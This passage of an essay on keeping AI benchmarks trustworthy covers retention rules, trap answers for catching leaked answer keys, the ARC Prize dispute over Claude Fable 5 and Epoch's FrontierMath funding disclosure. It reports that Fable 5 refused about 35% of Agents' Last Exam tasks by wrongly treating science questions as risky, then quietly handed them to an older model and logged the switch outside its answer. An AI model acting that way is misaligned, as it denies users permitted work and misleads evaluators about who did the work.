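The first premise fits the earlier worked example, in which a developer tunes when p × q × g > a. A retention rule reveals nothing about the task type, so p stays the same, and it doesn't change q, the chance that the tuned version is in service on test day. News of a safeguard may even lower g, the gain from successful tuning. When Artificial Analysis said in September that it would rely more on private material, it gave developers a reason to spend less time on published questions.

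Some details are better withheld until the test is over. The question writers' names would point developers to their papers, and a detailed list of the computers that store the questions would help a thief. The organiser can instead disclose which institutions have access and what terms they accepted.

As for the second premise, suppose a company will receive the questions on 1 June and may keep them for 30 days. A checker who knows this in April can run the company's current model on a set of similar questions and save the results. If a model trained after June improves much more on the official questions than on the similar ones, the checker has reason to suspect a leak. Someone who first hears of the arrangement in September may be unable to make this comparison, because the company may have withdrawn the older model by then.

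According to the Artificial Analysis methodology page, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the answers in AA-Briefcase. Each grading request contains the task's instructions and one of its marking criteria. These three companies' servers therefore receive parts of the marking scheme for a private test, while Moonshot's servers receive only the tasks. Nothing suggests that any company has used the material, but readers who want to compare Anthropic's Claude with Moonshot's Kimi on this test should know about it, and Artificial Analysis can tell them without making the test any easier.

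The main objection is that if the organiser explains how it will catch developers who train on leaked questions, dishonest ones will learn how to avoid being caught. For example, organisers sometimes put a unique string of characters in their files. A model that can repeat the string has probably seen the test, but a developer who knows the string can delete it and keep the questions.

The organiser can answer this by publishing the rules and keeping the specific traps secret. Suppose that it tells everyone that the stored answer key contains some false answers, which won't count towards the score, but doesn't say where they are. There are ten, and a system that has never seen the key has a 2% chance of giving each false answer by accident. The probability that it gives three or more of them is

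1 − (0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ + 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸) ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. An innocent developer has little to fear, and a dishonest one can no longer trust a stolen key. To find the false answers it would have to solve the questions itself, and by then the key would have lost most of its value. Lazear's secret speed patrols work in the same way when the fine is high enough.

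The organiser should also publish a hash of the list of traps before the test. Otherwise a developer accused of cheating could reply that the organiser had chosen the traps after seeing the answers. These traps catch only developers who have obtained the key. They do not detect test-task training, which needs no leak.

### Fable 5 and the thirty-day rule

In June 2026, conflicting safeguards left ARC Prize without a result for Claude Fable 5, a major new model from Anthropic. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every company whose models receive its semi-private tasks, but Anthropic released the model on 9 June under a rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it would not train on the data and would delete them afterwards, except where a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.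 It wanted the records because some kinds of misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests but said it would publish the results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Other customers had the same difficulty. Microsoft removed Fable 5 from the models its staff could choose in Copilot because the rule conflicted with its internal standard.

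Artificial Analysis made a different choice. It helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before the release, and ranked it first on its index on release day (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index then relied much less on private questions than version 5 does, so Artificial Analysis had less to lose from a leak. ARC Prize would have risked a set of games that took a long time to make and that it needed for every later model.

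ARC Prize had a clear policy but no arrangement with Anthropic for a model on these terms. If an organiser publishes its retention requirement along with an early announcement of the date, companies have time to say they can't meet it, and both sides can look for a solution. The organiser might choose some questions it is willing to let the company retain, test the model on those alone and label the score accordingly. First Proof had asked for zero retention months ahead and still could not get GPT-5.5 Pro on those terms for its trials. Early notice therefore doesn't guarantee an agreement, but it does give the organiser time to change its plans.

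ARC Prize continued testing Anthropic's models despite the dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the official result for Claude Opus 5, which solved five games that no AI had solved before.

Fable 5 raised another complication besides retention. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the tasks because it misclassified science questions as requests about cybersecurity or biology. It passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in its answer. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with its rivals twice, once on the tasks it completed alone and once on those for which Opus 4.8 produced some or all of the response. Anyone who saw only the final answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. An organiser that announces in advance that it will keep and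 publish such logs gives outsiders a way to detect these switches.

### What OpenAI knew about FrontierMath

When Epoch AI published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, it described the problems as new and unpublished but did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems.

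Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, later said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

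OpenAI may well have kept that promise. But it could have used the problems in other ways, such as deciding which version of a model to release or how long to let it reason. Google and Anthropic could not do the same, and for six weeks outsiders had no reason to ask whether the comparison was fair. OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better harness, and that the two tests had used different sets of problems. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had exploited its access.

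In January 2025 Epoch said publicly that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was preparing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start. When it later added a harder tier of 50 problems, it kept 20 of them from OpenAI entirely.

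These reserved problems let Epoch look for an unfair advantage by comparing a model's score on them with its score on the rest. The comparison isn't very sensitive. If a model solves 25% of both groups on average, the standard error of the difference between 50 reserved problems and 250 others is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067,

so even a gap of 13 points could be due to chance. If Epoch had divided the 300 problems equally, a gap of about 10 points would have been enough to raise suspicion. It could have arranged that most easily before OpenAI received the solutions, and outsiders could have asked for it if they had known of the agreement when the work began.
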